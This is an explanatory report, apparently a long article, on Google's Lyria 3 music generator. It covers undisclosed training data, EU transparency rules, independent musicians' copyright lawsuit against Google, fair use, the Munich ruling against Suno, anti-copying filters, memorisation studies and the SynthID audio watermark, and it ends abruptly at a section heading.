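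That assumption is reasonable, because Google's statement on Lyria 3 names YouTube and cites its terms of service, which would be odd if Google had used no YouTube uploads. But the statement doesn't specify which uploads Google used. The "specific agreements" could exclude much of the major labels' music while leaving in songs by independent musicians. They could also do the opposite, if the labels had agreed to training in return for payment.

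### Where the "licensed data" claim comes from

*Gemini's Music Generator* states that Google licensed Lyria 3's training data and calls this a significant change from Lyria 2, but it also lists the training data as "Undisclosed". The article refers to reports that Google trained Lyria 2 on copyrighted recordings without authorization. The best-known such report, from Billboard, appeared 15 months before Lyria 2 and was about the first Lyria model.

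Le Fil IA's *Google intègre la génération de musique par IA dans Gemini* (2026) reports that Google trained Lyria 3.5 exclusively on licensed content and that Google emphasises this. The French news site's AI agents wrote the article as a summary of a report in The Decoder. According to the site, a second AI model checked the sources, but nobody read the text before publication.

Outlets seem to have changed Google's wording as they repeated it. Google said it used material it "has a right to use". RouteNote's *Google doubles down on AI music creation with Lyria 3 Pro* reported that it was "only" using such material, which adds some emphasis but is probably what Google meant. Replacing "right to use" with "licensed" changes the meaning more, because it excludes the possibility that Google relied on fair use or another legal exception. It isn't clear whether these outlets copied each other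 or made similar mistakes independently.

Most readers would take "licensed" to mean that Google had made a deal with the owners of the music to train on it. YouTube's terms are themselves a licence, so one could defend the word in a broader sense, but even that wouldn't cover recordings that Google used under "applicable law" without any licence.

Google's published statements therefore don't support the claim that it trained Lyria 3 only on licensed music. The claim could still be true. Confidentiality clauses might prevent Google from naming its partners, but it could presumably say, without naming them, that all the music was licensed, which would reassure musicians and business customers.

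Google's silence doesn't show that it trained Lyria 3 on copyrighted work without a licence, or that any particular recording was in the dataset, though it makes the suspicion understandable. MusicRadar quotes a commenter on X who advised people to assume unlicensed use unless Google said otherwise.

### Does the EU require Google to disclose more?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. One aim is to help copyright owners exercise their rights, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Companies must use an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish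 government's open data site. Lyria 3 came out after 2 August 2025, so Google would have to provide a summary if the model counts as general-purpose.

No such summary appears to be public. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks these documents, had found 80 by early December 2026. Google's cover Gemini 3 Pro and the downloadable Gemma 4 models. The lab also lists 46 models whose required summaries it couldn't find. Fourteen of those are from Google, including Veo 3.1, but Lyria is on neither list.

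The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and at least one entry, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is questionable because Google names that model in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Lyria's absence from the list therefore doesn't settle whether it needs a summary.

#### Is Lyria 3 a general-purpose model?

The European Commission first checks that training took more than 10²³ calculations and that the model can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 7.5 × 10²² calculations, just below the threshold. Google hasn't published how many calculations it used to train Lyria 3.

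Lyria 3 arguably passes the second test because it writes and sings lyrics. But the model must also handle a wide range of distinct tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A model built for a narrow task can be exempt even if its training exceeded the computing threshold, and the article gives weather modelling as an example that would probably fall outside the rules. Google could argue that making music is also a narrow task, however many genres and languages Lyria covers.

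#### What a summary would reveal

A summary for Lyria could show whether Google licensed any audio for training and whether it used data from YouTube, if Google answered clearly. In the template, companies state whether they signed commercial licences with rights holders and whether those licences covered text, images, video or audio. They also report data collected from users of their other services.

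The answers could still be very general. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes the audio as recorded sound "including speech recordings and sound effects". Google doesn't name the most relevant internet domains, which the template calls for, and instead mentions publicly available websites in education, government, law and research. The AI Accountability Lab gave the document a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

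The template also has only three bands for the amount of audio. The middle band covers 10,000 to one million hours, so MuLan and MusicLM would both fall into it. A "yes" to the question about commercial licences could mean that Google had licensed the entire dataset or just a small part of it.

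## Did Google need permission to train on musicians' recordings?

No US court has decided whether Google needed permission to train Lyria 3 on musicians' recordings. A group of independent musicians sued the company over the model in March 2026. In June, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the musicians had given permission by putting their music on YouTube. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December 2026. A German court found Suno liable in a related dispute in July, but that judgment doesn't bind US courts, and Google's position differs from Suno's.

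### The musicians' lawsuit

Ten musicians and a company that releases one band's music sued Google on 6 March 2026, 16 days after Lyria 3 reached the Gemini app. The case is before Judge Sunil R. Harjani in the federal court in Chicago, according to Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026).

The fullest account of the musicians' claims is *Complaint* (2026), a 118-page filing by their law firm, Loevy & Loevy. The plaintiffs include David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter who sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound, and Stan and James Burjek, a father and son who record folk rock at home. They also include the four members of the Chicago band Directrix, the Atlanta producer Michael Mell, the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon, and Magnus Fiennes, who scored the BBC drama *Death in Paradise*. Kogon and Fiennes license music for film and television, one of the markets where they say Lyria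 competes with them.

All of them except Kogon had sued Suno and Udio the previous October, Music Business Worldwide reported. Google was the fourth AI developer the group had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026).

The musicians want to represent a much larger class of independent artists, which they define to include songwriters, producers, estates and small labels. The copyright classes would exclude works covered by a written agreement that expressly let Google train music generators on them. YouTube's general terms would presumably not count, so ordinary uploaders would stay in those classes.

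A class action could become expensive for Google. If a work was registered in time, US law lets its copyright owner claim $750 to $30,000 without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the class held 100,000 such works, the minimum damages would total $75 million.

*Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, a press release from the firm Loevy & Loevy, calls the lawsuit possibly the most comprehensive attack yet on the AI music business. The lawsuit contains 16 claims, some about what Google did with recordings during training and others about the songs Lyria makes for users.

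### Did Google copy these musicians' songs?

To prove copyright infringement, the musicians must show that they own the works and that Google copied protected parts of them without permission. They make separate claims for the recordings, the lyrics and the rest of the composition. They also accuse Google of giving copies of recordings to outside contractors for labelling and testing. The training claims don't require Lyria to produce anything that sounds like their songs, because a copy on Google's own servers can infringe.

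The musicians allege that Google converted recordings to its own formats, cut them into clips and turned the clips into tokens, making new copies at each stage. They also allege that it kept the copies made for the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3.

The musicians have no direct evidence that Google used their songs. They argue that their music was on YouTube while Google compiled its datasets, that Google gave artists no way to opt out, and that datasets this large were bound to include working musicians' recordings. Much of their technical account comes from Google's papers on MuLan and MusicLM, which don't show what Google used for Lyria 3.

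The argument from size is reasonable but limited. Suppose a composer had 80 songs on YouTube, each with an independent 2% chance of ending up in the training data. The probability that Google used at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. But the 2% is only an illustration, and the composer would still need to show which songs Google had copied.

In its motion to dismiss, filed on 8 June, Google called the idea that it trained on these particular works an "unsupported hypothesis". But it didn't make the lack of proof a separate ground for dismissing the direct copying claims. At this stage, a judge assumes that plausible factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim.

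If the judge lets the copying claims proceed, the musicians can seek Google's records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. They say these records would settle the matter, since a song is either in the dataset or not. The judge's decision could determine whether anyone outside Google sees what Lyria 3 was trained on, although the court might keep the details confidential.

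Google has a simpler objection to the claims of Mell and the members of Directrix, which is that their works weren't registered when they sued. The owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered it, and these plaintiffs had only applied or promised to apply. They may be able to register the works and sue again, but because of the late registration they could recover only their actual losses and Google's profits, not the fixed amounts per work.

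### Does YouTube's licence cover AI training?

Google's main defence is that it already had a licence. Under YouTube's 2019 terms, uploaders let YouTube "use" their content, including to "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works". The licence extends to YouTube's "Affiliates", which the terms define as the other companies in the Alphabet group, including Google. Copyright owners generally can't sue a company for copying they have licensed, so this argument could defeat the central claims before the court considered anything else.

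The dispute is largely about what Google may use the music for. Google points out that YouTube's 2008 and 2012 terms permitted use in connection with the business of YouTube and its affiliates, and argues that the licence covers Google's business. The musicians answered in late June that the terms allow use "in connection with the service", according to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026). They say this doesn't include using whole music catalogues to train and sell a competing generator.

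The licence's wording gives Google a serious argument that it covers training. Training involves copying, which is what "reproduce" means, and none of the passages Google quotes excludes machine learning. The licence also refers to the business of YouTube's affiliates, which includes Google's AI products. That reference would have little purpose if the licence only allowed YouTube to run its own website.

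Taken literally, however, Google's reading would also let any Alphabet company sell uploaded albums without paying the musicians. Hardly anyone would expect to agree to that by posting a music video. The musicians say artists put their work on YouTube on the understanding that the site will host, promote and monetise it. Courts also often interpret unclear terms in a standard contract against the company that wrote them.

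The musicians' narrower reading can explain most of the broad wording. YouTube has to copy a video to store it on several servers, convert it for different devices and make previews, so it needs permission to reproduce and adapt uploads even if it never trains an AI model. The narrower reading explains the reference to affiliates less well.

Even the narrower reading might not exclude Lyria entirely, because Google also uses Lyria 3 in YouTube's Dream Track. A court could conclude that training a model to make soundtracks for YouTube Shorts is connected with the service but training one for the Gemini app is not. That distinction would be hard to apply because Google used the same model for both.

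Google cites decisions from 2020 and 2022 in which courts relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, including a copyright case that involved the same licence wording. These decisions support applying the terms early in a lawsuit, but neither was about training a music generator. The narrower reading of the licence seems closer to what uploaders would have expected, though a judge who gives the literal wording more weight could well side with Google.

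Winning this argument could also hurt Google commercially. Complete Music Update pointed out that YouTube's artist relations staff would presumably prefer that Google's lawyers not make it at all.

### What if someone else uploaded the song?

Only a song's owner, or someone with the owner's authority, can license it to YouTube. Google says in its motion that the plaintiffs uploaded their audio files directly, but the details in the filing by Loevy & Loevy don't fully support that. Directrix's music reaches YouTube through a distributor called EmuBands. The filing doesn't list YouTube among the services for Mell's music, although it states elsewhere that the plaintiffs' works are available there. Episodes of *Freefonix*, a children's series for which Fiennes co-wrote more than 80 songs, are on YouTube, but the filing doesn't identify who posted them.

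In their response, the musicians dispute that they personally uploaded the works, accepted the version of the terms Google cites, or had authority to bind every owner, according to MLex. They also argue that Google can't establish these facts at this stage through a declaration from its lawyer.

The strength of Google's licence would depend on who uploaded each song.

| Who uploaded the song | Does Google have a licence through YouTube's terms? |
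|---|---|
| The owner of both copyrights | Yes, for whatever uses the terms cover |
| A distributor | Only if its contract with the musician let it grant these rights |
| A fan without permission | No, because the fan had no rights to give |
| A band playing someone else's song | For the band's recording, but not for the composition |
| One of several co-writers who own the song together | Probably, for the composition, because US law generally lets one co-owner grant a non-exclusive licence |

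Songwriters who never upload anything can still have their music on YouTube through hundreds of cover versions by other people. YouTube may have a separate agreement with the songwriter's publisher, but permission to stream a song doesn't necessarily include permission to train on it.

Songs posted by fans are also a problem for Google's defence. US law gives platforms some protection from liability when users upload infringing material, but Google doesn't argue in its motion that this protection covers training an AI model on those uploads. It would need another justification for using these songs, such as fair use.

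The co-ownership rule could help Google. All four members of Directrix are credited as songwriters and copyright owners. If one of them had validly accepted YouTube's terms, the other three might be unable to undo the licence, although co-owners normally have to share any income from it.

These differences between uploads also create a problem for the musicians, because a class action works best when the same question decides everyone's claim. If the court had to investigate who posted each song, under which version of the terms and with what authority, it might refuse to let thousands of artists sue together.

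### Missing names and locked files

The musicians also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects information identifying a work, such as the artist's name, the title or a recording's serial number. They allege that Google lost this information when it converted recordings into tokens. They must show that Google removed it intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would enable or hide infringement.

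Google replies that the plaintiffs don't specify what information each file contained, that the alleged process was automatic, and that they describe no concrete harm. In federal court, a plaintiff without a concrete injury lacks standing, so the court can't hear the claim.

This claim looks weaker than the one about copying. Converting a file for training can discard its labels even if nobody is trying to hide where it came from. The musicians point out that the text used to train MuLan included artists' names and song titles, which weakens the theory that Google wanted to erase the connection between the music and its owners. They can still argue that Google should have kept those details attached to each copy.

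Another part of the DMCA prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a streaming service. The musicians allege that Google or its suppliers did this to obtain songs from Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and similar services. They cite no specific instance, and it isn't obvious why Google would have needed songs from those services, given how much music it already had on YouTube.

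Google says it had no reason to bypass anything, because the musicians gave it access by uploading their songs. That would be a good answer to a claim about YouTube, but it doesn't address copies that allegedly came from Spotify. Google also objects that the musicians don't identify a circumvention tool.

In October 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit by YouTube creators, who accuse TikTok's owner, ByteDance, of scraping millions of YouTube videos to train video generators. The judge found it plausible that the creators had been harmed and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

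The ruling threatens companies that take videos from YouTube more than it threatens Google, which owns YouTube and doesn't need to bypass its protections. The ruling's finding on harm could still help the musicians answer Google's argument about standing, though Judge Harjani doesn't have to follow it. Other courts may also disagree about circumvention. Apple, which faces a similar claim, has argued that the YouTube creators suing it are relying on the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

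### Did Google take voiceprints?

Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It covers voiceprints, which are sets of measurements that can identify a person by voice. A company that collects voiceprints must publish a policy on how long it keeps them, inform the people concerned and get their written consent.

The musicians argue that Google couldn't have taught Lyria 3 to sing realistically without extracting such measurements from singers' recordings. They also cite the privacy notice for ProducerAI, the music service Google bought in February, which mentions extracting a "biometric voiceprint" from vocal recordings. Google says that passage is about recordings users upload and has nothing to do with the plaintiffs. It adds that the musicians don't identify any step in training where it isolated an individual singer's voice, and that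 by their own account it removed the artists' names.

Google also argues that the musicians haven't identified a voiceprint in Magenta RealTime, even though its parameters are public. This is weak evidence about Lyria 3, because Magenta RealTime was trained mostly on instrumental music.

The stronger objection is that a model can learn how singers sound in general without keeping a separate record of each one. Judge Harjani accepted a similar distinction in a 2024 case against X, the social network. The plaintiff claimed that software that computes a unique code for every uploaded photo must have scanned people's faces. The judge dismissed the claim because computing such a code doesn't necessarily involve scanning the face in the photo.

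The voiceprint claim has one advantage for the musicians, because Google accepts that YouTube's terms don't provide the specific written consent that Illinois requires. But Google argues that federal copyright law overrides the state claim, since enforcing it would take back rights that the musicians had licensed.

### Claims about the songs Lyria makes

Several other claims depend on what happens after training, when people use Lyria. The table summarises the main ones.

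| Claim | What the musicians must show | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory infringement | Users infringed, and Google intended its service for that purpose | It didn't encourage infringement |
| Vicarious infringement | Google could control users' infringement and profited directly from it | Controlling its own software isn't the same as controlling users |
| False endorsement | Google used their identities in a way likely to make people think they approved | They aren't well known enough, and no listener was confused |
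| False advertising | Google's misleading statements cost them business | They link no lost business to its statements |
| False copyright information | Google knowingly named the wrong creator to help or hide infringement | Crediting the user who requested a song isn't false information about the musicians |
| AI copies of their voices | Google knowingly distributed recognisable copies to the public | Lyria 3 sends each song only to the user who asked for it |

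The musicians don't identify any Lyria song that copies their music or voices, although anyone with a Google account could have tried to produce one. Lyria may still copy, but the lack of an example makes the claims about its output much weaker than the claims about training.

The musicians would also need to show more than a close imitation to prove that their recordings were infringed. US copyright in a recording protects only its actual sounds, so another singer may legally imitate them, although the composition is protected separately.

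A Supreme Court decision has made the contributory claim harder to win. On 25 March 2026, 19 days after the musicians sued, the court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a dispute over internet customers who pirated music. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. Plaintiffs can prove that intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

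The musicians had based their claim on Google's knowledge that people might use Lyria to infringe and on its contribution to any infringement. After *Cox*, knowledge isn't enough, and they would need evidence that Google wanted people to copy existing songs. Google's public statements discourage copying. The decision has little effect on the musicians' main claims, however, because they accuse Google of making the training copies itself.

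### Would training count as fair use?

Even if YouTube's licence didn't cover training, Google could argue that it needed no permission because training was fair use. Google doesn't argue this in its motion, but Complete Music Update expects it to do so later. That would be normal, because fair use depends on evidence that a court usually doesn't have at the start of a case.

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, including whether it is commercial or creates something new; the nature of the original work; how much of the work the defendant used; and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor decides every case, which is one reason the results are hard to predict.

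On the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, Google would probably argue that Lyria learns general patterns from recordings and uses them to make new songs. In its motion, Google already calls Lyria "another transformative tool". The musicians would reply that Google used music to make more music and sells the result. The next two factors, the nature of the works and the amount copied, look less favourable to Google because songs are highly creative and the musicians allege that Google copied them whole.

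The effect on the market may matter most. The musicians argue that 30 seconds is a standard length for music in advertisements and podcasts, so customers who once paid for a licence can now generate a track for free. This is plausible, particularly for background music, but the musicians don't name a customer they have lost.

The musicians also compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google trained on permissively licensed stock music. They argue that the difference in quality shows how much Google gained from other people's copyrighted recordings. The comparison can't establish that, because Magenta RealTime's small size and its design for live playing could account for much of the difference. The argument also depends on Google having trained Lyria 3 on unlicensed recordings, which the musicians still have to prove.

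#### What courts have decided so far

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge approved the training but not the company's permanent library of pirated books, so how Google obtained its recordings could matter. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge suggested that other authors might win with better evidence that AI-generated books would flood the market. That argument fits music well, because a generator can produce songs far faster than a band can.

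The most closely watched music cases in late 2026 were about lyrics in language models. At a hearing in late October, a federal judge in California called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that the answers about which kinds of AI output were in dispute weren't clear, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November, a judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had copied lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

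Neither development settles whether Google could train a music generator without permission. A judge's remarks at a hearing aren't a ruling, and the publishers can refile their claims after the November dismissal. A music generator could also affect the market differently, because a service that produces finished songs competes with songwriters more directly than a chatbot that occasionally quotes lyrics.

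Losing the fair use argument might not be entirely bad for Google. Complete Music Update points out that if every AI company had to license its training music, Google would have an advantage over start-ups because it already has relationships with the music industry and a system for managing rights. Google would still have to pay for past training, and the amount could be very large if a court allowed a class action.

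### The Munich judgment against Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society. The court found Suno liable for works its model had memorised and for infringing output, according to Constantin.

A model memorises a song when its parameters retain enough of the song to reproduce recognisable parts. A memorised song can legally count as a copy inside the model, even before anyone asks for it. The same court had reached that conclusion about song lyrics in November 2025, in another GEMA case, against OpenAI. A company whose music model has memorised songs therefore faces legal risk from the model itself as well as from the songs that users generate with it.

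The court also took jurisdiction over training that Suno had carried out entirely in the United States. If higher courts accept the Munich court's approach, AI companies that train in countries with more favourable copyright law will have less protection when they sell their services in Germany. It isn't clear whether Suno has appealed, so the judgment may not be final.

Unlike Suno, Google owns a major video platform where musicians upload their work. In a similar case, it could therefore invoke YouTube's terms as well as its contracts with music companies. A German court would still have to decide whether those agreements covered AI training, and songwriters represented by GEMA may never have accepted YouTube's terms themselves.

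The evidence also differs, because the Munich court found that Suno had produced infringing songs, while the musicians suing Google haven't identified any from Lyria. Lyria 3.5 also blocks requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. Constantin considers these blocked requests close to what the court found Suno liable for. Such filters can reduce infringing output, but they don't remove a song that the model has memorised.

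## What keeps Lyria 3 from copying a song or imitating an artist?

Google relies on a usage policy, prompt filters, a check of finished songs against existing content, and reports from people whose rights a song may violate. These safeguards mainly target copied songs and cloned voices. At launch, they still let Lyria 3 make a song in the general style of an artist named in the prompt. Google hasn't published how often the filters fail, and it conceded in February that its approach "might not be foolproof".

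Suppose a user asks the Gemini app for "a slow piano ballad in the style of Ilse Marrow, about a lighthouse". Marrow is an invented singer with an invented hit called "Salt on the Window".

### The usage policy

App users must follow Google's terms of service and generative AI policy, which prohibit violating others' intellectual property and privacy rights. In the model card, Google DeepMind applies the same policy to companies that build Lyria into their own products.

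The request for a lighthouse ballad doesn't obviously break these rules. The policy also depends on users recognising a violation, which they often can't do. Someone who has never heard "Salt on the Window" won't notice if Lyria 3 copies its chorus.

### Prompts that name an artist

At launch, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Gemini would treat an artist's name as "broad creative inspiration" and create a track with a similar style or mood. The example request should therefore produce a sad piano song that broadly resembles Marrow's music without imitating Marrow.

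Google didn't explain how the app does this. Its developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3*, mentions an internal "prompt rewriter" that interprets plain-language instructions. The rewriter could replace "Ilse Marrow" with something like "breathy vocals and sparse piano", so the name never reaches the part of the system that makes the music. But Google doesn't say that the rewriter handles names this way.

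According to the guide, filters also check every prompt and block requests for specific artists' voices or copyrighted lyrics, which looks like a stricter rule. Google lists the same restriction for Lyria 3.5.

The two rules are compatible because asking for a singer's voice is different from naming the singer as a reference. The prompt "Sing this in Ilse Marrow's voice" would trigger the block, but asking for a song "in the style of Ilse Marrow" might not.

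There is no clear evidence that Google replaced one rule with the other. Google repeated the "broad inspiration" rule on 25 March, in the post that announced Lyria 3 Pro for developers. The block appears in the guide to Lyria 3, so it wasn't new in Lyria 3.5. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide*, which covers an instrumental-only version, lists "artist intent checks", so some screening for artists probably predates Lyria 3.

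The Gemini app and the developer service may still behave differently, since Google hasn't said whether the app refuses requests for voices. Other companies' products can differ too. Artlist's help page *Lyria 3* says any artist or song name in a prompt will block the request, though this could be Artlist's own filter.

It is also unclear whether the launch rule still applies in the app, which now uses Lyria 3.5. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* points out that Google's July announcement of that version dropped the earlier statement that Lyria was "not for mimicking existing artists". Google didn't mention artist names in September either, when it brought Lyria 3.5 to the app, but these omissions don't show that the rule changed.

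### The check on finished songs

After Lyria 3 generates a song, filters check it against "existing content". Google hasn't specified what that content includes, how similar a song must be to fail, or what happens to songs that fail. Google Cloud's *Lyria* lists "recitation checking" for business customers, presumably a search for reproduced material, but doesn't explain it.

Content ID would be an obvious tool for Lyria's output check. The YouTube system compares uploads with reference recordings that rights holders supply. The musicians suing Google point out that it already runs Content ID, but the company doesn't appear to have said whether the check uses it.

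#### How audio fingerprinting works

Audio fingerprinting is a standard way to recognise a recording. Systems differ, and Google may use another method for Lyria, but a common design has four steps:

1. Software measures how strong each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the strongest peaks, which usually survive noise and compression.
2. It combines nearby peaks into codes. One code might represent a peak at 440 Hz followed 0.3 seconds later by one at 660 Hz.
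3. It looks for the same codes in a database of known recordings, which also lists where in each recording they occur.
4. It checks whether the matches line up in time. Suppose codes from 2, 5 and 9 seconds into the new ballad also occur 62, 65 and 69 seconds into "Salt on the Window". The gap is 60 seconds each time. If many codes share that gap, the ballad almost certainly contains a passage from the song, because chance matches would have scattered gaps.

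This method can recognize a near-identical recording from a few seconds of sound. It works much worse when a new singer and band perform the same melody, because the peaks change.

| What the ballad contains | Would a fingerprint match? | Does US copyright protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A near-identical copy of Marrow's recording | Very likely | The composition, and possibly the recording |
| Marrow's melody with a new singer and band | Probably not | The composition |
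| A new song in a voice like Marrow's | No | No, though other laws may protect the voice |
| A new song in Marrow's general style | No | No |

A copied melody in a new recording is therefore the most serious gap, because it can infringe copyright and still pass a fingerprint check.

#### Software that recognises cover versions

Some programs compare the musical content of two recordings instead of their exact sound. *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (Koutsikos, Prokopiou et al., 2026) tested whether such programs could detect plagiarism by AI. It used three music generators to rework 20-second excerpts from 70 real plagiarism disputes. The test also included altered copies and unrelated music, for a total of 350,654 pairs of excerpts.

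The researchers first used CLEWS, an existing model for recognising cover versions, with a cut-off chosen mainly to avoid false accusations. They then trained a second program to analyse CLEWS's measurements in more detail. The table shows the share of related pairs each one detected.

| Type of pair | CLEWS with a simple cut-off | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Original and a copy with altered pitch or speed | 95.2% | 99.3% |
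| Two songs from a real plagiarism dispute | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| Original and an AI reworking | 15.0% | 56.5% |

Even the better program missed more than two-fifths of the AI reworkings, though some of those may resemble the original so little that missing them isn't much of a failure. The generators also worked from the original audio, whereas Lyria 3 normally starts from text or a picture, so its accidental copies could be easier or harder to find.

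A stricter filter would also reject more original songs. For AI reworkings, about a quarter of the trained program's positive results were wrong. Lyria 3 was producing about two million songs a day in the spring, so a filter that wrongly rejected one in 1,000 would block about 2,000 legitimate songs daily.

### Reports from rights holders

If the ballad passes the filters, the last safeguard is a report from someone who notices a problem. Google invites people to report content that may violate their rights or someone else's, but it doesn't say in the launch post how quickly it responds or what it does with the song.

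Reporting works only if the right person hears the track. In court, Google has stressed that Lyria 3 sends each song only to the user who asked for it. Marrow would probably never hear a copied chorus that a user shared with one friend. If the user uploaded it to YouTube, Content ID might catch a copied recording, but removing that upload wouldn't stop Lyria 3 from producing the same chorus for someone else.

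### How often do music models memorise songs?

A model can copy music without being asked to, because it may have memorised part of its training data. When thousands of recordings fit a description, a diffusion model learns what they have in common, but when only one fits, the most accurate prediction is that recording. Very specific prompts therefore raise the risk of copying, as do duplicates in the training data.

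Google hasn't published memorisation results for Lyria 3, but its researchers published some for MusicLM in 2023. They picked training recordings at random, gave the model up to ten seconds of each and had it continue for five seconds. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the original exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. The closest approximate matches tended to be repetitive passages. The test covered only the network that sets a piece's structure, and it compared tokens, so it could have missed a copied melody with a different sound.

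#### A newer test

A 2026 experiment suggests that this kind of test can miss most copies. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) examined MixAudio, a model from the South Korean company Neutune that generates instrument parts from audio examples. The researchers generated 994 parts, half of them using inputs from the training data. Four programs searched the training data for similar recordings and flagged 171 parts, which three of the researchers then listened to.

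The listeners confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 of them, the training data contained a second copy of the recording the model had received as its example, so it may have followed the example instead of recalling the copy. The remaining case, about 0.1% of the 994 parts, clearly reproduced a different training recording. The copying recurred in all eight further attempts with the same inputs, but in none of eight attempts without the accompanying music.

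A test modelled on MusicLM's found just one of the 32 reproductions and wrongly flagged 33 other parts. Neutune's own program, musicDNA, found 29, though about half the parts it flagged were false alarms. The comparison favours musicDNA somewhat, because the program was used to help choose the 171 parts and the listeners worked on the project. Still, the first test's poor result is a good reason not to treat MusicLM's low figures as proof that copying was rare.

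The experiment also shows how hard it is to remove every duplicate. Neutune had licensed its training music, yet some recordings were in the collection twice. Google removed duplicates from Lyria 3's data too, but hasn't said how thoroughly.

#### Lyrics as a trigger

MixAudio doesn't generate vocals, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test the effect of lyrics. They expect lyrics to increase copying of compositions, because the words of an existing song are a very specific prompt.

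Results from an open song generator suggest that averages over many songs can hide individual copies. *YuE* (2025), a paper on the predecessor of YuE2, compared 1,200 training examples with 1,200 songs that the model generated from their lyrics and a 30-second excerpt. A program for recognising covers scored them as much less similar than known cover versions, and the developers concluded that the model was creating original music. But *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which the same model reproduced songs when given their lyrics.

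Google's block on copyrighted lyrics is therefore useful, but it may not catch every case. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that researchers have found weaknesses in the lyric filters of both commercial and open song generators. It also reports that few developers measure memorisation, even though the Munich judgment against Suno was based partly on it.

Developers can also try to prevent copying while a model generates a song. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes one such method, which steers a diffusion model away from memorised material. Google hasn't said whether Lyria 3 uses anything similar.

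### Imitating a style without copying

Marrow could lose work even if the ballad copied nothing, because an advertiser might settle for a new song with the same mood as "Salt on the Window". Human imitators could always offer this, but they need time and skill, while Lyria 3 takes seconds. If Google trained the model on Marrow's recordings, the model may also have learned Marrow's style from them without Google paying for it.

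The usual reply is that copyright protects particular works, not styles. Musicians learn by imitating each other, and a singer who owned "sad piano ballads with breathy vocals" could stop thousands of others from singing them. But the boundary isn't always clear. Koutsikos and colleagues note that courts consider melody, harmony, rhythm and overall impression, but have no agreed standard for how much similarity is too much. Imitating a recognisable voice can raise separate legal issues, such as the false-endorsement claim in the musicians' lawsuit.

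Filtering out artists' names doesn't remove every link between a model's songs and the artists it learned from. Vohra and colleagues generated songs with ACE-Step 1.5, using material associated with 100 artists but no artist names. From the sound alone, software picked the right artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 1% by chance and 44.9% for the artists' real recordings. Listeners might not notice a resemblance, though, and Lyria 3 may behave differently.

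The legal reply is a good argument against letting anyone own a style, but it doesn't make up for Marrow's lost income. Google could do more than the law requires, for example by ignoring artist names altogether or paying artists who agree to let people use their names in prompts. It has already tried something close to the second option with the licensed voice clones in the original Dream Track.

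## How are the songs marked as AI-made, and can the mark be trusted?

Google puts an inaudible watermark called SynthID in every song it generates with Lyria. If Google's software finds the watermark in a recording, an AI tool very probably made or altered at least part of it. If it finds nothing, the song could still come from another company's generator, or from Lyria if somebody edited it heavily. Google hasn't published error rates for the audio watermark, and neither YouTube nor any major streaming service appears to use it to label songs for listeners.

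### Hiding a pattern in the sound

Google DeepMind (2023) announced the audio version of SynthID with the first Lyria model. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, software converts a finished recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the chart, then converts the chart back into a sound wave. The watermark is therefore part of the sound and remains if someone renames the file or deletes the title and artist fields.

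Google DeepMind says only that the last step "leverages audio properties" to keep the mark inaudible. *Audio Detector*, a help page from the voice and music generation company ElevenLabs, which also uses SynthID, explains that the pattern sits at frequencies masked by the existing audio. Masking occurs when a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency. For example, a cymbal crash can hide a faint pattern that would be obvious during a silent pause.

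MP3 compression makes this harder, because an MP3 encoder saves space by discarding detail that listeners wouldn't notice. An inaudible watermark has to be placed in much the same detail, so it must be strong enough to survive compression without becoming audible.

### How a detector can find it

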